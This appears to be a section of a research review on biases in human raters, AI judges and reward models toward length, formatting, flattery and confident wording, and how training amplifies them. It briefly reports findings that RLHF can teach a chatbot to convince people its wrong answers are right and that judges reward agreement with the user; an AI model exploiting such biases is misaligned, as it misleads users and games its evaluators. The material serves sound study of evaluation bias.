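The longer legal answers may have contained more useful analysis. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests extra length that is supposed to add nothing, along with list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrites a response to have more of it, then rewrites the result to have less. Raters compare the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting applies to both.

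People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. Prolific workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge. By majority vote, people chose the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People chose the response with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 47.5%.

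People may still have a length bias, since the padding may have lowered quality. If each rater chose the longer response about 39% of the time (log-odds of −0.45), the majority would choose it 33.7% of the time, as observed. Those raters would have a length bias of 0.55 if the padding lowered quality by 1 on the log-odds scale, almost the same as the pull among the lawyers, and no length bias if it lowered quality by 0.45.

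The rewriting also changed more than length. In the published example, the shorter response lists three benefits of exercise in plain words. The longer one uses harder words, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A rater might dislike the longer response for its jargon or like it for its detail.

Voters disagreed more about length than about any other feature. The published agreement figures imply that all three voters made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs with a majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. Some people may like padding while others dislike it, but each worker could judge at most three pairs per feature, which is too few to tell who has which preference. Screening raters would require many more pairs per person.

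### When people cannot check the answer

Length and tone may matter more when raters don't know enough to judge the content. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this by keeping the AI's answer the same and changing only the explanation. Each of 179 people estimated the chance that the AI's answer was correct for 40 questions.

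Each answer had nine possible explanations, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". Each person saw only one of the nine for any question. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and the middle length had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

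People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, a person had a 54% chance of rating a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 57% with the nine-word version and 50% from guessing.

Stated confidence also had a strong effect. Trusting "I am sure" more than "I am not sure" is usually sensible, but the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the AI model was. In the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the AI's ordinary explanations. A preference for confident wording is therefore a bias only to the extent that the wording doesn't correspond to accuracy.

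Most of these people couldn't have checked the answers from their own knowledge. When they replaced the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. More expert raters might rely less on length and tone, so organisers should measure bias on questions that are as hard for raters as their ordinary work.

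### Hedged and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tone affects how well people find errors. Each of 800 people saw one AI explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and short text was or wasn't acceptable. The researchers planted an error in some explanations and randomly varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" in confident ones.

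| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A confident tone lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with a neutral one. This would reduce a 69% chance of reporting a contradiction to 58%. Crowdworkers also marked fewer errors in assertive responses in the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues.

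Tone made almost no difference to how much people agreed with the AI's moral judgment or said they trusted it. An organiser who asked only for an overall verdict would not have seen that tone affected how well people found errors. People who miss more errors in confident text also don't always prefer it. On moral questions, they may rely on their own opinion of the conclusion.

Park and colleagues estimated a single effect of tone across explanations with and without planted errors, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. To distinguish these effects, control items would need a correct and a faulty version in each tone.

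*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows why hedged correct answers matter. In one condition of a collaborative task, the researchers added hedges to all 36 wrong turns and to none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. A rater who rejected anything hedged would do as well here as one with good judgment.

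In another condition, an AI worker hedged according to its own uncertainty, hedging 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that hedges lower acceptance whether or not the content is correct.

### Incongruent and matched pairs for AI raters

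AI models now supply a large share of preference data, and researchers use the same designs to test them. An early example is LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs from 2023 in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. In its adversarial pairs, the worse response has superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of these pairs, so the right answers are much clearer than the built-in answers in *JudgmentBench*.

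*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges, all now old models, on 200 LLMBar pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response 84% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 74%, GPT-4o 73% and Llama 3.3 70B 67%. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its score to 87%. This suggests that some of its errors came from not checking the instruction carefully, which better prompting can fix.

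Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, try to separate such errors from bias. They take pairs with human labels and add one of 12 features, such as length, formatting or assertiveness. In one example, a plain response correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the other begins with "Undoubtedly" and states the opposite. Their bias measure counts only pairs that the judge got right before the change, so mistakes it was already making don't count as bias. They find that biases vary widely between judges, both among chatbots and among reward models.

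People often change their answers by chance, so this method would need an adjustment for human raters. With a quality gap of 1, an unbiased rater who gets a pair right will get the same pair wrong 27% of the time on a second showing, even without any added feature. The organiser would have to subtract this rate before attributing changed answers to bias.

Zhou and colleagues also use a strong AI model to remove pairs in which the alteration has made the worse response the better one. This precaution is sensible, but a checking model with a length bias may wrongly remove the pairs on which length has the most influence. Testing on the remaining pairs would then make other judges with the same bias look better than they are.

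Tests of tone often use matched pairs. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had AI models rate job interviews with the same technical content in hedged or confident wording. Llama 70B rated 7 of the 11 confident interviews as showing at least basic competence, but only 2 of the 11 hedged ones. The sample is too small to show how large the bias is.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every AI judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with phrases expressing certainty or doubt, especially doubt. A judge may therefore prefer a plain statement to both a hedged one and an emphatic one, rather than always favoring more confidence. Control items should include all three versions, because comparing only hedged and emphatic wording wouldn't reveal this pattern.

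An organiser can also use pairs that people have rated as equally good, instead of writing matched pairs. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Audio Judge* with chatbot responses converted to speech, and found that every AI judge they tested preferred the longer response. However, if the people who rated these pairs favoured longer responses, the longer response in a tied pair would be slightly worse. The test therefore measures only how much more the AI judges favour length than people do.

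The AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also favored flattery more than people did. They preferred the response that agreed more with the user in about 75% to 85% of comparisons, while people chose it in about half.

### Padding and truncation

A judge that prefers long responses may be rewarding useful content or just the number of words. Soumik tried to separate these with two kinds of response pairs. In 50 padded pairs, a model expanded a short response without adding facts, so neither version should win. In 25 truncated pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to about 40% of its length, so the longer version should win.

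The judges could also declare a tie. The length score in the table is the share of padded pairs in which a judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The detailed prompt required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and Soumik ran it with the responses in both orders.

| Judge | Length score, simple prompt | Length score, detailed prompt | Full answer chosen in truncated pairs, simple prompt |
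|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

If there were no ties, a score of 0.44 would correspond to a length bias of 0.94, which is close to the bias of 1 in many of the earlier examples. With 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favour longer responses with the simple prompt. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are too close to zero to show a preference either way.

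Soumik concludes that all five judges can recognise a more complete answer. The evidence is good for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which nearly always chose the full answer and did not favour padding. It is weaker for the other three, because a preference for length would also lead them to choose the full answer. A stronger test would add incongruent pairs, in which a short, complete answer is paired with a long one that leaves out something important.

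The detailed prompt raised the average length score from 0.18 to 0.33. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary comparisons, from 58% to 69.5%. An organiser who chose the prompt that made this judge agree most with people would therefore have chosen the one with the higher length score. The people who labelled MT-Bench may have favoured length, but the detailed prompt could also have improved the judge's reasoning.

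In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposedly expanded response was shorter than the original, which a word count would have revealed before the test. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so about a third of the test didn't contain the padding it was meant to measure.

Four of the five judges also had a strong preference for formatting. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale as the length score, the four scored between 0.40 and 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. To check whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. The four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

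Another volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because Soumik had shuffled the order, this person cast 14 votes for formatting and 16 for plain prose, almost exactly what an unbiased rater would give. Soumik noticed the repeated answer and excluded the volunteer, but someone who clicked at random would have been harder to spot.

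## Reward models and preference datasets: what bias gets through

Developers mostly train on votes about ordinary responses, with no matched pairs. The simplest way to look for length bias in such data is to count how often the longer response won.

### How often longer responses win

The 73% win rate for longer responses in MultiPref (log-odds of 0.99) comes from 30,847 judgments, after Ferrara and colleagues excluded ties. The result hardly depends on their cutoff of 1.5 times as many words. The log-odds were 0.91 with a cutoff of 1.25 and 1.05 with a cutoff of 3. They would have risen much more if the preference for longer responses grew steadily with the ratio. The annotators seem to have responded mainly to whether one response was clearly longer, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did.

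Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness look very different. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These averages probably include the earlier conversation shared by both responses in a pair, which would shrink the percentage difference but not the absolute difference of 16 characters, or about three words.

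That small difference doesn't prove that length mattered less to these raters, because the average depends on how much the responses differ in length as well as how often the longer one wins. The average difference would be 16 characters if the two responses in every pair differed by 35 characters and the longer one won 73% of the time, or if they differed by 400 characters and the longer one won 52% of the time. Some of Anthropic's pairs also concern harmful requests, where a short refusal can be the better response, and this could offset a preference for length elsewhere.

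Length does carry some information about these votes. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the response's length as an extra input, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.

Arenas, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, are another large source of votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe the French government's arena, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that visitors may favour longer or more confident answers, and that some may vote without reading both carefully, but they don't measure either effect. Visitors don't need accounts, so nobody can link a person's votes across sessions to estimate their bias.

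### Separating length from the rest

A chatbot that writes long answers may win arena votes because its answers are better or because voters prefer longer answers. Adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots can partly separate the two explanations.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 70% of the time when A's answer is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter. If A's answer is longer in 80% of the comparisons, the longer answer wins 65% of the time overall, which is log-odds of 0.62. In the regression, the coefficient is 0.52 for A being the stronger chatbot and only 0.32 for length. The regression can also estimate a formatting term, as long as the longer answer isn't always the one with more formatting.

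Even the 0.32 isn't necessarily bias. Chatbot A may write more on questions where it has more to say, in which case its longer answers are better. Ferrara and colleagues' theorem shows that votes alone can't separate the value of length from a bias that every rater shares.

One option is to add a separate measure of quality. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, with 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers on several criteria. In separate regressions, length and the ratings of clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation in the clinicians' preferences than the ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did.

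This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because clarity and completeness are real qualities. Each regression also used only one group of features, so any predictive power the groups share is counted for both. A clinician's first impression could affect the ratings as well as the vote.

Elhassan and colleagues also try to correct the votes by reversing any in which a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other as more accurate or less harmful. This treats the clinician's detailed ratings as a kind of gold answer. It helps only if style affects the overall choice more than it affects the detailed ratings.

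### How a planted bias grows in training

The true bias of artificial raters is known. Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of responses and added signatures to most of them, with names that signalled gender (woman or man) and race (Black or white). Sixty artificial raters then voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 toward women's names and about 1 toward names associated with Black people. The researchers trained chatbots on these votes, with and without their correction, BA-DPO.

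| Chatbot and type of name | Before training on votes | After ordinary training | After training with BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5 billion parameters), woman's name | 50% | 96% | 54–55% |
| Small, Black-associated name | 52% | 99% | 60–61% |
| Larger (8 billion parameters), woman's name | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Larger, Black-associated name | 52% | 99% | 55–56% |

A rater with a bias of 1 picks the favoured name only 73% of the time when the responses are otherwise equal, yet the chatbots ended up using it at least 96% of the time. The reason lies in how direct preference optimization turns scores into behaviour. A setting called β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. If training treats a feature as worth *c*, the odds that the chatbot uses it are multiplied by:

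e^(*c*/β)

Ferrara and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that setting, a bonus of 0.33 multiplies the odds by 27, which turns an even split into 96%. The small chatbot therefore reached 96% by learning about a third of the annotators' bias toward women's names. Learning all of it would have made the odds about 22,000 to 1.

### Individual biases without gold, the shared level by choice

BA-DPO also recovered the differences between these annotators without gold answers, with correlations of at least 0.95. Its estimates predicted votes held back from training about as well as the true biases did.

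The estimated sizes of the biases were less accurate than the correlations suggest. For race, the annotators belonged to three groups with average planted biases of 2.62, 1.11 and −0.34. The estimates were 1.90, 0.83 and −0.22, which are in the right order but all too close to zero. An organiser could use such estimates to find the most biased raters, but not to tell how biased they are.

Conditions were also unusually good, because the artificial annotators voted exactly as the model assumes and each gave more than 400 judgments. MultiPref's annotators averaged about 136 judgments each, of which about 80 compared responses that clearly differed in length. Even if all those responses were equally good, one annotator's estimated bias would have a standard error of about 0.25.

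Knowing who cast each vote did not matter for correcting the chatbot. A version of BA-DPO with one bias figure for the whole pool removed about as much of the shift as the version with a separate figure for each rater, because only the bias that raters share can affect a trained chatbot.

The votes don't determine the shared level, so developers can choose how often the chatbot shows the feature. Ferrara and colleagues took the small chatbot that had signed with women's names 96% of the time and trained it toward chosen targets without using any votes. With a target of 50%, it signed with women's names 50% of the time and with Black-associated names 47% of the time. Targets of 30% and 70% worked nearly as well.

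An even split is a reasonable target for names, but length has no obvious equivalent, so its target would have to come from annotators known to be unbiased or from gold pairs. For example, if the pool's average bias measured on gold pairs were 0.6, a developer could treat 0.6 of MultiPref's 0.99 as bias and the other 0.39 as quality.

### What happened with real votes

Ordinary training on MultiPref lengthened the small chatbot's average answer by 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), from 289 to 385, and the larger chatbot's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase.

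Nobody knows whether half was the right amount. The estimated shared bias was about 0.8 with the small chatbot, 0.7 with the larger one and between 0.6 and 0.7 with a third chatbot, although all three learned from the same votes. Such differences would be expected if the votes don't determine the level of shared bias.

Ferrara and colleagues also judged the correction by comparing how well each chatbot's learned preferences predicted new votes on pairs of responses that differed clearly in length and on pairs that didn't. After ordinary training, the small chatbot was about 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed. After BA-DPO, the gap was 2 points or less. This is good evidence that the chatbot relied less on length, but some gap might be justified if annotators were right to prefer many of the longer responses.

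Formatting won votes about as strongly as length, but ordinary training raised the small chatbot's rate of using it only from 58% to 62%, which is within the range of chance. This is possibly because only 26% of judgments involved a difference in formatting, while 59% involved a clear difference in length. Two features with similar win rates can therefore have very different effects on a chatbot.

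### Why reward models look more biased than raters

In a sample of training data for the Skywork reward models, people chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list. Reward models trained on the full collection scored the list version higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Training seems to have amplified the bias.

Some increase would occur even if the reward model had learned the raters' bias exactly. A rater with a log-odds bias of 0.64 picks the list 65.5% of the time because human choices vary. A reward model that adds 0.64 to the score of every list will score the list higher every time the responses are otherwise equal. Comparing the score difference with the raters' log-odds, instead of counting wins, shows whether training has amplified a bias.

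The two percentages also come from different pairs. When people judged the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, so most people seem to have liked the lists too.

A fairer comparison uses the same pairs for people and reward models. Averaged over the five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward model clearly relied on these features in a way those people did not. But different people labelled the training data, and they may simply have had different tastes.

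The same researchers reduced the problem by training reward models on extra pairs in which the response with more of the feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. After using incongruent gold pairs as checks, an organiser could also train reward models on them, if other pairs are set aside for testing.

### Length bias in either direction

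Newer reward models can be biased against length. Fein and colleagues tested five on school mathematics problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words in the concise version and 477 in the verbose one, and the incorrect answers averaged 184. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Difference |
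|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about the same length, yet it would rank first of the five models on a test in which every correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias against verbose answers to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

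An AI model wrote the verbose versions, and part of the drop could be due to mistakes or confusing steps it added, which would justify a lower score. The test also didn't pair short correct answers with long incorrect ones, so it doesn't show whether the newer models make fewer mistakes when the wrong answer is the long one.

A reward model's length bias can also vary with the task. Skywork-Llama-8B gave verbose mathematics answers lower scores, but on a broader set of prompts its scores correlated positively with length (0.27). An organiser who uses a reward model to select gold pairs should check it for length bias on the kind of work raters will do.

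Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without new votes. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on verbose and concise correct answers, then removed that component before the model produced a score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 84% to 47%, which showed that it was poor at recognizing correct answers.

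### When correcting length creates another bias

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. They trained four copies at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
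|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained chatbot, so the penalty caused the changes, and the reward model's ordinary scores alone did not make the chatbot overconfident.

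Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges add words and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

Ferrara and colleagues found similar effects. When they trained the small chatbot on MultiPref with a strong length penalty from an earlier method, its answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share with formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary training. In one run with the planted biases, they corrected for gender but not for race. The chatbot still used Black-associated names 99% of the time, and the correction removed only 28% of the shift toward women's names.

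A correction can also look successful on average and fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. This matters because training mostly compares responses to the same prompt.

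Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The result also depends on which chatbot the developer trains. None of the 30 published studies of corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a new bias. They recommend training with at least two starting chatbots, then checking the outputs for changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user.

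### A check aimed at length alone

These experiments changed reward models and training, not the selection of raters, so they don't prove that a length check would have the same side effect. It could if raters with little length bias tend to have some other bias. Suppose half the raters have a length bias of 1 and no confidence bias, and the other half have a confidence bias of 1 and no length bias. If a length check removes half of the first group, the pool's average length bias falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but its average confidence bias rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

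Raters who are trying to pass could cause a similar shift. If they learn that the longer response is often wrong, they may rely more on tone or formatting when they are unsure. Gold pairs that vary several features separately would help the organiser notice this. These pairs would not reveal a bias that appears only when the developer trains the chatbot, so the developer also needs to test the chatbot's answers.

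### Confidence in reward models

Most of the early evidence on confidence comes from three 2024 papers. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people who labelled preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings to responses and found that reward models favoured high ratings regardless of the response's quality. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human feedback could make a chatbot better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

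Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models still tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. A hedged wrong answer should score higher than an unhedged one, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it did so only 2% to 38% of the time.

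On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer higher more than 98% of the time, both on questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. Its preference for plain wording was therefore almost unrelated to whether it could answer the question.

The four newer models lost 23 to 31 points when the correct answer was hedged, while DeBERTa lost only 9. The newer models also penalised verbosity, so efforts to remove a bias towards long answers may have strengthened the bias against hedging. However, these models differ from DeBERTa in many other ways, and the hedge adds seven words. A better test would compare hedged and plain answers of the same length.

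None of this shows where the reward models' confidence bias came from. It could have come from people who dislike hedging, from AI-written training data, or from how developers curated the data. To find out, a researcher could train reward models on the same responses with different sets of votes, including one from raters who did well on gold pairs with hedged correct answers.

The bias also doesn't always reach the chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model that lost 27 points on hedged correct answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but the chatbot became more confident only when they added the length penalty. Longer training or a different starting chatbot might have changed the result, so a developer needs to train with and without each correction to see which step introduces the bias.
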